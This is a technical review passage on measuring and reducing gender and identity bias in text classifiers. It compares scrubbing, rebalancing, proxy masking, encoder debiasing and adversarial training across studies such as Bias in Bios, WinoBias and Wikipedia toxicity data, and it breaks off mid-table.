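If male and female surgeons wrote the same kind of biography apart from names and pronouns, deleting those words would close the TPR gap between the two groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training each of their classifiers twice, once on full biographies and once on biographies without first names, pronouns and titles. They evaluated the second version on biographies with the same words removed.

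### Three classifiers from before BERT

The three classifiers were simple by current standards. The first is a bag-of-words model, which records which words occur in a biography but not their order. It predicts the occupation by logistic regression, which gives each word a weight for or against each occupation. The second represents each word by a fixed vector from fastText, a collection of word vectors learned from web text, and applies logistic regression to the average of those vectors. The third is a recurrent neural network that processes the fastText vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and learns how much weight to give each word.

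With the gender words in place, the bag-of-words model recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the model recognised. The same pattern held across occupations, with women tending to do worse than men wherever they were the minority. Deleting the gender words weakened the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women:

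| Classifier | With gender words | Without gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The gaps also narrowed, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues count this as a case where fairness can improve with little loss of accuracy. But the gaps remained very large in some occupations, and they still correlated with existing gender imbalances at above 0.7. To see the effect over time, the researchers simulated ten rounds of recruitment with the recurrent network, where only people whose occupation it recognised entered the next round's pool. The minority gender's share shrank each round.

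### Swapping the pronouns

To find out how much the classifiers relied on pronouns, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names from the test biographies and swapped every pronoun and title for the other gender's, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The recurrent network changed its predicted occupation for 4.6% of the biographies, the bag-of-words model for 5.5% and the word-vector model for 12.2%. Even the lowest rate amounts to about 4,600 of the 99,335 test biographies.

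Many of the changes in the bag-of-words classifier's predictions followed stereotypes. It labeled some female rappers as models, and some female surgeons as professors or physicians, until the swap gave them male pronouns. It labeled some male paralegals as attorneys until the swap gave them female pronouns.

The swap shows how a classifier would treat the same text with different pronouns, but not how it would have treated a female surgeon had she been a man, since her career and the way she described it might also have differed. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw this distinction, which helps explain why deleting the pronouns leaves so much of the gap in place.

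De-Arteaga and colleagues also gave unscrubbed biographies to the recurrent network they had trained on scrubbed ones, to test what happens when only the training data is scrubbed. This network put much more weight on *she* than the one trained with pronouns did, even though *she* had never appeared in its training biographies. They attribute this to the fastText vectors, which carry information about words missing from the training data. A pretrained encoder carries even more of this information, so scrubbing only the training data is risky.

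### Fine-tuning RoBERTa on scrubbed text

In 2022, Orgad and colleagues ran the most detailed test with a modern encoder. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four versions of the training data: the original biographies, a scrubbed version, and two balanced by gender within each occupation, one by oversampling and the other by subsampling.

Each version went through ten training runs with different random seeds, which also changed the split between training and test data. Each run made ten passes over the training data, and the researchers kept the model from the pass with the best validation accuracy. They subsampled the test set in every case. The table gives averages over the ten runs, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from training on the original text.

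| | Original | Scrubbed | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.861 | 0.851* | 0.852* | 0.861 |
| TPR gaps, sum | 2.39 | 2.02* | 2.15* | 1.60* |
| TPR gaps, correlation with share of women | 0.76 | 0.70* | 0.73 | 0.32* |
| FPR gaps, sum | 0.075 | 0.057* | 0.085* | 0.030* |
| Independence | 0.009 | 0.005* | 0.008 | 0.001* |
| Separation | 0.327 | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.204* |
| Sufficiency | 9.45 | 4.93* | 8.32* | 1.22* |

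Scrubbing nearly halved the sufficiency gap and cut the summed FPR gap by a quarter. The TPR gaps shrank less, from an average of 8.5 points per occupation to 7.2. Separation fell by 9%, but it varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Ten runs were too few to detect a change of this size.

Some of the remaining TPR gap is sampling noise. The dataset has only about 140 female rappers, so a test set holding a quarter of the data contains about 35 of them, and balancing keeps about 35 men. A perfectly fair classifier that recognised 80% of rappers would still show a typical gap of about 8 points between two groups of that size. Averaging over ten runs doesn't remove this noise, because the researchers add up absolute gaps, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. The noise is negligible for professors, who number in the tens of thousands. All four versions of the training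 data are affected, so their ranking should be sound, but the true proportional improvements are probably somewhat larger than those in the table.

Subsampling did better than scrubbing on every measure in the table. It discards about a quarter of the biographies, yet accuracy stayed at 0.861. Orgad and colleagues attribute its advantage to the link between gender and occupation, which remains in the training data after scrubbing. Scrubbing removes only the most obvious signs of gender, and a probe could still predict gender from the scrubbed model's representations better than chance. In subsampled data, every occupation has as many women as men, so learning a person's gender doesn't help the model guess the occupation. However, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports that rebalancing left the bias of a fine-tuned BERT mostly unchanged.

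Orgad and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated their experiments with DeBERTa, a later encoder.

### What the scores can and cannot be compared with

The scores have different scales, so a sufficiency score of 9.45 next to a separation score of 0.327 doesn't mean sufficiency is the model's worst problem. The scales differ partly because the scores add up different numbers of distances. With 28 occupations, independence is the sum of two distances, one for each gender, while separation and sufficiency each add up as many as 56, one for each combination of gender and occupation. The sufficiency score also depends on how far apart two occupations are, and because occupations like "nurse" and "rapper" have no natural distance between them, its size partly reflects a convention.

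Even the percentage changes are hard to compare between rows, because the sufficiency and separation distances respond differently to the same change in predictions. A 48% fall in the sufficiency score and a 9% fall in the separation score don't mean that scrubbing is five times as good for sufficiency as for separation.

Orgad and colleagues also report precision gaps, which sum to 0.015 for the original text, or about a twentieth of a point per occupation. Gaps that small are hard to reconcile with TPR gaps averaging 8.5 points and FPR gaps of the size they found. The precision figures are therefore best left aside, and the sufficiency score is the safer guide to what a prediction means for each gender.

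Sufficiency depends heavily on the make-up of the test set, so an improvement measured on the balanced test set may not carry over to the pool of people a recruiter sees, and may even reverse.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have biographies that would suit a surgeon or a physician equally well, and that 60 of the men but only 20 of the women are surgeons and the rest are physicians. Without pronouns, the classifier cannot tell these people apart and gives them all the same label. "Physician" is the better label because it is correct for 120 of the 200. But it is correct for 80% of the women and only 40% of the men, which is a large violation of sufficiency. A balanced test set drawn from the same people would have 20 surgeons and 40 physicians of each gender. The same label is then correct for 67% of the women and 67% of the men, so the violation disappears.

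With the pronouns available, the classifier could have labelled the men surgeons and the women physicians, and been right about 140 people in the original pool instead of 120. It would also have labelled every female surgeon in this group a physician. On the balanced test set, where gender alone gives no clue to occupation, deleting the gender words should lower accuracy only slightly and might raise it.

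Accuracy nevertheless fell by a point in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, plausibly because deletion damages the text in other ways. For example, a sentence that begins "graduated from Lehigh University" has lost its subject, and RoBERTa's pretraining text contained few sentences like that.

### The same deletions with a frozen encoder

When Orgad and colleagues froze the encoder, they did five training runs for each version of the data, and scrubbing made most of the scores worse.

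| | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, scrubbed | Frozen, original | Frozen, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.807 |
| TPR gaps, sum | 2.39 | 2.02 | 3.09 | 3.15 |
| FPR gaps, sum | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.112 |
| Independence | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Separation | 0.327 | 0.296 | 0.336 | 0.432 |
| Sufficiency | 9.45 | 4.93 | 12.0 | 13.8 |

For the frozen encoder, every change from original to scrubbed text is statistically significant except the small rise in the TPR gaps.

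Damage to the text could also explain this. A fine-tuned encoder can adapt to sentences without subjects, whereas a frozen one processes them with weights fitted to ordinary prose. A mismatch between training and test data is another possibility, since Orgad and colleagues describe scrubbing as a change to the training data. If their test biographies kept the pronouns, the classification layer had to handle a kind of representation absent from its training data, much like De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network when *she* reappeared. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

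Rebalancing, in contrast, worked well with the frozen encoder, where the whole improvement came from the classification layer. Subsampling cut sufficiency from 12.0 to 1.48, and oversampling cut it to 2.11, a far larger effect than oversampling had with fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues suggest that oversampling does little for a fine-tuned model because training repeatedly on the same few biographies encourages it to learn the link between gender and occupation.

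### Removing names when the pronouns have to stay

Scrubbing is harder to apply to some tasks, such as coreference resolution, in which a model decides which expressions in a text refer to the same person. Deleting the pronouns would remove the words the model has to resolve. Orgad and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based coreference model on OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of texts, and tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs about people in various occupations. In a typical pair, one sentence says that the physician hired the secretary because he was busy, and the other replaces "he" with "she". A model free of gender bias would connect the pronoun to the physician equally often in both versions.

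The researchers measured bias as the difference in F1, a combined score for precision and recall, between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. Without intervention, the difference was 6.6 points. They tried replacing people's names and other named entities in the training texts (anonymisation), and adding copies of the texts with male entities replaced by female ones (counterfactual augmentation).

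| Training data | F1 difference | TPR gaps, sum | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6 | 4.88 | 1.25 | 8.68 |
| Anonymised | 7.3 | 4.87 | 1.34 | 8.82 |
| Augmented | 2.3 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.01 | 0.56 | 1.56 |

Anonymisation alone changed none of these measures significantly. Augmentation cut the F1 difference by about two-thirds and slightly improved the model's score on ordinary OntoNotes text, from 76.4 to 77.2. Adding anonymisation to augmentation had little further effect.

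Anonymisation fails because removing names leaves two patterns in OntoNotes intact. The dataset contains more male pronouns than female ones, and it refers to men by their occupation more often than it does women. Augmentation adds the missing female examples. Earlier research had used the two methods together, so it could not show that augmentation accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias.

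### Deleting a word or neutralising it

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) compared deleting gender words with changing their word vectors. They trained a recurrent network like De-Arteaga and colleagues' third classifier on the biographies, using fixed GloVe word vectors as input. They extended the original scrubbing list with the pairs of gendered words that an earlier debiasing method used.

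That method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016, finds a direction in the vector space that separates words such as *he* and *she*. It removes this component from supposedly neutral words, such as *nurse*, and keeps it in words that are gendered by definition. Prost and colleagues also tried a stronger variant that removes the component from every word, so *he* and *she* end up with the same vector.

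| Word vectors | Accuracy | Average absolute TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| Unchanged, with gender words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 |
| Standard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 |

Deleting the words reduced the gap by 2.1 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Strong debiasing reduced the gap about as much but lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. This difference in accuracy supports the idea that deletion removes useful information along with gender, because strong debiasing leaves a pronoun in the sentence and hides only which pronoun it is. Prost and colleagues give the same explanation. They report no error margins, so the difference between gaps of 0.070 and 0.069 is too small to interpret, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to take seriously.

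Standard debiasing widened the gap by nearly a third because it made the pronouns easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the unchanged vectors their small, inconsistent gender components partly mask the signal from the pronouns. Standard debiasing removes those components. In the strong variant, removing the gender direction from every word gave a gap of 0.103 on its own, while merging the paired words gave 0.080. Merging, the step closest to scrubbing, therefore accounted for most of the strong variant's reduction in the gap.

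### Scrubbing combined with debiased encoders

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, asked whether text scrubbing works better when the encoder has also had treatment for gender bias. They used BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a related encoder that shares weights between its layers, and compared the ordinary version of each with three debiased versions:

- Context-debias retrains the encoder so that its vectors for stereotyped words, such as *nurse*, are at right angles to its vectors for gender words.
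- Sent-debias leaves the encoder's weights alone and subtracts a gender direction from the vector for the whole text.
- Counterfactual pretraining trains the encoder on text in which gender words have changed places.

The researchers fine-tuned each version separately on original and scrubbed biographies. They considered the standard list of words to scrub very limited, so they added many more gendered words and first names. They used only 14 occupations, the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men.

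| TPR difference | BERT-large, original text | BERT-large, scrubbed | ALBERT-large, original text | ALBERT-large, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.127 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.120 |
| Counterfactual pretraining | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.142 | 0.127 |

Debiasing the encoder did almost nothing by itself. Scrubbing lowered the TPR difference in seven of the eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth. The error margins are between 0.01 and 0.03, so no single comparison is convincing, and the ranking of the combinations could easily be due to chance. The consistent direction is better evidence that scrubbing helps a little. Accuracy hardly changed.

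Tokpo and colleagues also swapped the gender words in the test biographies and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For the ordinary BERT-large, the average change was 0.051 after training on the original text and 0.033 after training on scrubbed text. The second figure would have been zero if the test biographies had been scrubbed too, because the two versions of each would have been identical. The models trained on scrubbed text therefore still responded to gender words in new text. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data teaches the model that a pronoun makes no difference to the label, which deletion cannot do. With this method, the average change fell to 0.008. The TPR difference fell to 0.122, about the same as with scrubbing.

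The average gaps in the three studies give a rough idea of how much scrubbing achieves:

| Study and model | Occupations | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost and colleagues, recurrent network | 28 | 9.1 points | 7.0 points | 23% |
| Orgad and colleagues, RoBERTa | 28 | 8.5 points | 7.2 points | 16% |
| Tokpo and colleagues, BERT-large | 14 | 13.5 points | 12.5 points | 7% |
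| Tokpo and colleagues, ALBERT-large | 14 | 13.8 points | 12.7 points | 8% |

Tokpo and colleagues found larger gaps at least partly because they chose the least balanced occupations. They used a longer word list but got smaller reductions, possibly because their test biographies kept the gender words.

Researchers can also use the data to choose which words to delete. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* reports that deleting pronouns from the biographies was not enough because other words also encoded the bias. The bias did fall when BERT was fine-tuned on biographies without the 75 words that revealed most about gender. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), a linear classifier on RoBERTa still had an RMS gap of 11.2 points between men and women on biographies without pronouns and other gender indicators.

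### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies find much larger effects, on a task where the bias has a known and simple cause. Both use FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs that combine biographies from Bias in Bios with invented qualifications. Each CV has a fair score, calculated from the qualifications and the type of job, and a biased score that disadvantages women. The researchers train a model on the biased scores, then use the fair scores to check which candidates it should have chosen. Gender is not among the listed qualifications, so the model can reproduce the bias only by inferring gender from the biography.

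Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, kept BERT and RoBERTa frozen and trained a small network on top. When the network was trained on the biased scores, women made up 30.6% of the top 500 candidates with BERT and 33.0% with RoBERTa. The researchers then measured which words contributed most to the scores and replaced the ones that revealed or suggested gender, along with the names, with the mask token used in pretraining. When the network was retrained on the same scores, women made up 49.2% of the top 500 with BERT and 51.0% with RoBERTa. The share of the truly best 500 candidates that the model found also rose, from 71.2% to 75.4% with BERT and from 69.8% to 73.0% with RoBERTa.

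Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine sources of text vectors, from GloVe to two of OpenAI's commercial models, on the original biographies and on FairCVdb's own scrubbed versions. They checked how many of the 100 best candidates, 49 men and 51 women, appeared in each model's top 100. With RoBERTa, the top 100 included 44 of the men and 18 of the women when the model used the original text, and 39 of the men and 34 of the women when it used the scrubbed text. The gap in recall therefore fell from 54.5 points to 12.9. Across all nine sources, the gap was 49 to 63 points before scrubbing and 9 to 21 points after, always in men's favour.

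There are so few candidates that one person changes either rate by about two points, so small differences between the nine sources mean little. The researchers also chose each model's settings partly to keep men's and women's scores similar, with different tolerances for original and scrubbed text, so the fall is not purely an effect of scrubbing. But the fall is much too large for these details alone to explain.

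Both studies used frozen encoders, as in the experiment where scrubbing made Orgad and colleagues' results worse. The most important difference is probably the labels. FairCVdb's biased scores depend directly on gender, so hiding gender removes the cause of the bias. It also improves the choice of candidates, because the training scores were wrong. Occupation labels in Bias in Bios are usually correct, and a classifier can miss a female surgeon because her biography is unlike those of most surgeons, whether or not it contains *she*. Peña and colleagues also replaced words with a marker that BERT and RoBERTa know from pretraining, which probably does less damage than deleting them.

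Newer generative models still respond to signs of gender in the same biographies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied only the first name, inserting each one into the same 270 biographies for a given occupation, and asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to predict the occupation. The model recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names, and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted first names before swapping the pronouns, so their swap test could not detect this effect. The Llama experiment used prompts without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would survive training on scrubbed biographies.

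## Experiments that separate pretraining from fine-tuning data

Deleting gender words from biographies leaves much of the TPR gap in place. The remaining bias could come from the fine-tuning data or from what the encoder learned in pretraining. To separate the two, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda et al., 2022) compares a pretrained RoBERTa with a randomly initialised one, both fine-tuned on the same data. It tests the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is correct, cleaning a pretrained model once could prevent harm in every application built on it.

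### RoBERTa with and without pretraining

The first task was predicting people's occupations from their biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, with the pronouns already deleted. For each occupation, the researchers divided the model's true positive rate (TPR) for women by its TPR for men.

The second task was detecting toxicity in just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. The researchers tracked 50 identity terms, such as *gay* and *Muslim*. They describe their measure as a comparison of false positive rates: a high value for *gay* means that the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments containing the word more often than other harmless comments. Their printed formula is different. With its symbols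 put into words, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{toxic and mentions the term})}{P(\text{not flagged} \mid \text{toxic})}$$

This formula compares false negative rates, the shares of toxic comments that the classifier misses. To compare false positive rates, it would need "flagged" instead of "not flagged" and "harmless" instead of "toxic". In the slides for their talk, Steed and colleagues again describe it as a measure of wrongful censorship, so the formula is probably a misprint. They could not release the code that measured bias, which would have settled the question. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, which repeats the experiments with BERT, prints the same formula.

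Pretraining made less difference than the hypothesis predicts. Without it, accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the pretrained model's. On the comments, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, and the correlation was 0.64. The median bias shrank modestly, but the largest biases, including the one against the term *gay*, did not.

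Steed and colleagues also applied Sent-debias to the pretrained model before fine-tuning. At 50 times the standard strength, the pattern across occupations still had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. Tokpo and colleagues object to the test the study used to confirm that Sent-debias had reduced bias in the pretrained model, because it depends on associations inside the model, which Sent-debias does not change. But in their own experiments, which used other measures, they also found that debiasing the encoder did little by itself.

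### Removing comments that mention a group

For the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues scrubbed the data by removing whole comments, not just the identity terms in them. They removed either all comments that mention an identity term or only the toxic ones. The table shows how the resulting pattern of bias across the 50 terms correlates with that of the ordinary pretrained model.

| | Nothing removed | Toxic mentions removed | All mentions removed |
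|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the reference) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.09 |

When the model was pretrained, the terms that attracted the most false positives still did so after the researchers removed them from the fine-tuning data, but this pattern disappeared when the model had no pretraining. The 0.93 correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias, so by itself it doesn't rule out a smaller bias for every term. However, the researchers report that scrubbing appeared to reduce bias only when the model had no pretraining and they removed every mention.

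Steed and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that the fine-tuned model labels the word *gay* toxic even when it is the whole text. Web pages often use the word as an insult, and RoBERTa learns this usage in pretraining. The bias could then arise if *gay* gets a vector similar to those of abusive words. Fine-tuning on comments that contain other insults would teach the classifier that such vectors indicate toxicity, so it would label *gay* toxic too. They present this account as speculation and did not trace these steps inside the model.

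A model with random weights starts with no such associations. If a word never appears in its fine-tuning data, the word's vector stays close to random, so the original pattern is unlikely to appear. The model is also a poor classifier, but this alone doesn't explain the correlation of 0.09, because the correlation was 0.64 when the comments stayed in. Even a few mentions were enough for the randomly initialized model to learn the same biases as the pretrained one.

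### The regression and the failure of scrubbing

Steed and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the bias each source explains. For the biographies, it has the form

$$\log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{pronoun preference} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{share of women} + \dots$$

The pronoun preference measures how strongly the model favours *she* over *he* before fine-tuning, in sentences such as "she is a nurse". The share of women is the proportion of an occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that are about women. The omitted terms account for differences between sentence templates and between versions of the model.

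A 10-point increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. Reducing the pronoun preference by 0.3, as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with an increase of only 0.5%. In the unmodified pretrained model, pronoun preference alone explained 3% of the variation in bias between occupations, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. The statistical precision is probably overstated because the 140 data points come from 28 occupations, each counted five times with different templates.

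For the comments, the researchers used RoBERTa to complete sentences about each group and measured how negative the completions were. An increase of one standard deviation in negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and a 10-point increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate.

The fine-tuning data therefore seems to explain most of the bias, yet removing the relevant comments hardly helps. These results are compatible because the regression compares different terms, while scrubbing changes the data for a given term. A term that often appears in insults on Wikipedia probably also appears often in insults elsewhere on the web. If so, its share of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data also measures what RoBERTa learned about it in pretraining, perhaps better than the sentence completions do. The regression attributes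 this overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning to the fine-tuning data.

The correlations in the table suggest that either source can produce much of the bias. A model with no pretraining learns a similar pattern from the comments, and a pretrained model keeps its pattern without them. Removing only one source therefore does little to reduce the bias.

Pretraining may matter more when developers adapt a generative model by prompting it rather than fine-tuning it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports that biases in coreference resolution before and after prompting are highly correlated.

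### The disagreement about rebalancing

Steed and colleagues also rebalanced the biographies, discarding some from the majority gender until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The resulting pattern of bias correlated at 0.94 with the original. The repeat with BERT also found almost no effect. Orgad and colleagues, however, found that the same kind of subsampling was the most effective intervention, cutting the correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women from 0.76 to 0.32.

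| | Steed and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Pronouns already deleted | Names and pronouns kept |
| Main evidence | Correlation between bias before and after | Size of the gaps, and their correlation with the share of women |
| Test set | Apparently unbalanced | Balanced within each occupation |
| Passes over the training data | 3 in the main text, 5 in the appendix | 10, keeping the best model |

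The metrics may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. A correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after rebalancing is compatible with much smaller gaps afterwards. But if the gaps before rebalancing also have a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women, the gaps afterwards must have a correlation of at least 0.49 with that share, and Orgad and colleagues' figure is 0.32. The calculation is approximate, because one study uses ratios of TPRs and the other uses differences.

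The test sets probably matter little, since balancing a test set hardly changes the TPR gaps. Training length is a more plausible reason. Shorter training leaves the encoder closer to its pretrained state and could preserve associations that balanced data would otherwise weaken. But rebalancing can work without changing the encoder. When Orgad and colleagues froze it, subsampling still lowered the correlation with the share of women to 0.15.

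The most likely reason is that Steed and colleagues, and the researchers who repeated the study with BERT, had already deleted the pronouns. In full biographies, a classifier can use *she* to predict that someone is a nurse, but after rebalancing the pronoun no longer helps. The bias that remained may have come mainly from differences in how men and women describe their work, which rebalancing doesn't change. Rebalancing both scrubbed and unscrubbed biographies in one experiment would test this explanation, but neither group did so.

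### Masking proxies as well as identity terms

In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, members of the same team (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) propose another reason why scrubbing fails. Pretraining may tie identity terms to the words around them, because the model is trained to predict each from the other. Those words can then act as proxies when the identity term is missing.

Their method, D-Bias, replaces both identity terms and likely proxies with the mask token before fine-tuning. It finds proxies by calculating how strongly each word $w$ is associated with an identity term $a$ in the training data:

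$$\mathrm{nPMI}(w; a) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

Here $p(w,a)$ is the probability that the two words occur in the same sentence or document. The score is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. D-Bias masks every word whose highest score with any identity term reaches a threshold.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on 89,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting the 50 identity terms into toxic and harmless templates. The last column of the table is the standard deviation of the FPR across terms, in percentage points.

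| Words masked in training | Accuracy | Average FPR | Spread of FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 7.3% | 23.9 |
| Random 30% of words | 96.0% | 7.7% | 23.8 |
| Identity terms | 95.8% | 7.7% | 24.2 |
| Identity terms and proxies (D-Bias) | 96.6% | 1.8% | 6.5 |

Masking only the identity terms did not help. The ordinary model flagged nearly every harmless sentence that contained *gay* or *homosexual*. D-Bias reduced the false positive rate for *gay* to either 38% or 18%; the paper's text and a figure caption give different numbers.

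The test sentences evidently still contained the identity terms. If the researchers had masked the terms there too, sentences from the same template would have been almost identical, and the differences between terms would have largely disappeared. A moderation system could mask incoming comments in the same way, but this would remove the information about which group a comment was about.

On real comments, D-Bias reduced the average FPR from 3.6% to 1.7%, while masking identity terms alone gave 3.4%. However, average accuracy across the terms fell from 90.7% to 89.8%. A lower FPR with lower accuracy suggests that the classifier missed more toxic comments. This is plausible because the words most strongly associated with *gay* include abusive slang, which helps detect abuse.

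Proxies may not fully explain Steed and colleagues' result either, because the bias survived when they removed whole comments, including any proxies in them. But the same slang may still have appeared in comments that mentioned no group, so the experiment doesn't rule proxies out.

On the biographies, D-Bias reduced the RMS gap from 14.5 to 8.8 points and accuracy from 86.0% to 84.4%. Masking only gender words left a gap of 10.3 points, and masking a random 30% of words left a gap of 11.0, so some of the improvement may come from masking in general. Panda and colleagues describe these biographies as already stripped of names and pronouns, so it is unclear which words the gender-word version masked.

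The BERT repeat included another method of finding proxies, which scored words by their position along a gender direction in a set of word vectors. Removing high-scoring words reduced bias about as much as removing the 75 words closest to *he* and *she* in BERT's own vectors.

### Choosing words from the classifier's own decisions

Instead of starting from a list of identity terms, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, start from the words that a trained classifier relies on. Their framework has three steps:

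1. The explainer estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's decisions and ranks the words.
2. The identifier, which uses GPT-3.5-Turbo, picks out the words related to characteristics that the UK's Equality Act protects, such as race, religion and disability.
3. The moderator removes or replaces those words in the training data, or removes the sentences that contain them, and the developer trains a new classifier.

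Greco and colleagues applied this to a BERT toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Of the 400 words that contributed most to a toxic label, GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 93 as protected. Two experts marked 72 and 66, so the model was somewhat overinclusive. A fixed list of 51 identity terms from earlier research matched only 9 of the 400.

After the researchers removed every training sentence containing a protected word, 37 of the new classifier's top 400 words were protected. Deleting only the protected words from the sentences left 40. Replacing those words with synonyms worked less well, leaving 56 or 80 depending on the method. The F1 score stayed the same or rose slightly with both kinds of removal.

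Sixteen of the 37 words left after sentence removal were among the original 93. The classifier still relied on them even though the researchers had removed the sentences containing them from the fine-tuning data, which fits Steed and colleagues' view that pretraining supplies some of the associations. The other 21 were new, so removing one set of words can lead a classifier to rely on others. This also happened in a sentiment classifier, where deleting protected words left as many protected words among the most influential negative and positive words as before, nearly all of them new.

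Greco and colleagues count the protected words among those that most influence a classifier, but they do not measure differences in error rates between groups. A classifier could have fewer protected words among its most influential and still wrongly flag text containing *gay* as often as before, so their results don't contradict the finding that scrubbing leaves gaps in false positive rates.

### Toxicity classifiers in 2026

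Identity terms still mislead newer classifiers. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on comments from news websites. The model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 94% of the time. That rate fell to 76% when the harmless comment mentioned Black people and the toxic one mentioned no group.

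Surana then gave more weight to rare combinations of identity and label, a method similar to rebalancing. This raised the 76% to 82% but made the model's scores less reliable for the same group. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability of toxicity and the observed frequency. Before reweighting, it was 8.5 points higher for comments about Black people than for comments that mentioned no group. Afterward, it was 23 points higher. A given score therefore differed more in meaning between groups, which is a failure of sufficiency. Only 146 test comments mentioned Black people, and small samples inflate calibration error, but Surana tested both models on the same comments. Another method, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, removed most of the difference by making calibration much worse for all groups.

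Large language models used as classifiers also produce uneven false positives, but not all of the difference comes from the identity term. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. When only the group named in the sentence changed, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. Differences in missed hate speech, however, persisted when the sentences were the same.

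## Experiments that train the encoder against an adversary

Adversarial training penalises the encoder whenever another network can predict the protected attribute from its representations. It acts on those representations directly, whereas masking or deleting words in the fine-tuning data leaves the encoder's pretrained associations largely in place.

### How the training works

A discriminator, also called the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the same representation that the task classifier uses. Its weights change to reduce its own loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is high when it predicts badly. The encoder and classifier minimise a different quantity:

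$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

Because of the minus sign, this total falls when the discriminator does worse. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the discriminator's performance counts relative to performance on the task.

Elazar and Goldberg combined the two goals using gradient reversal. A layer between the encoder and the discriminator passes the vector on unchanged. During backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the discriminator's gradient by $-\lambda$. The discriminator's weights therefore change to improve its predictions of the attribute, while the encoder's weights change to make those predictions worse.

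### A fresh classifier recovers the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained recurrent networks to predict a tweet's sentiment and whether it had mentioned another user. They used the tweets' emojis as sentiment labels, then deleted them from the text. The race labels came from a corpus covering 2.8 million users. The gender and age labels came from PAN16, a dataset of 436 Twitter users whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

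During adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of chance (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its output, using the same architecture and tweets as for the discriminator.

| Task and attribute | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
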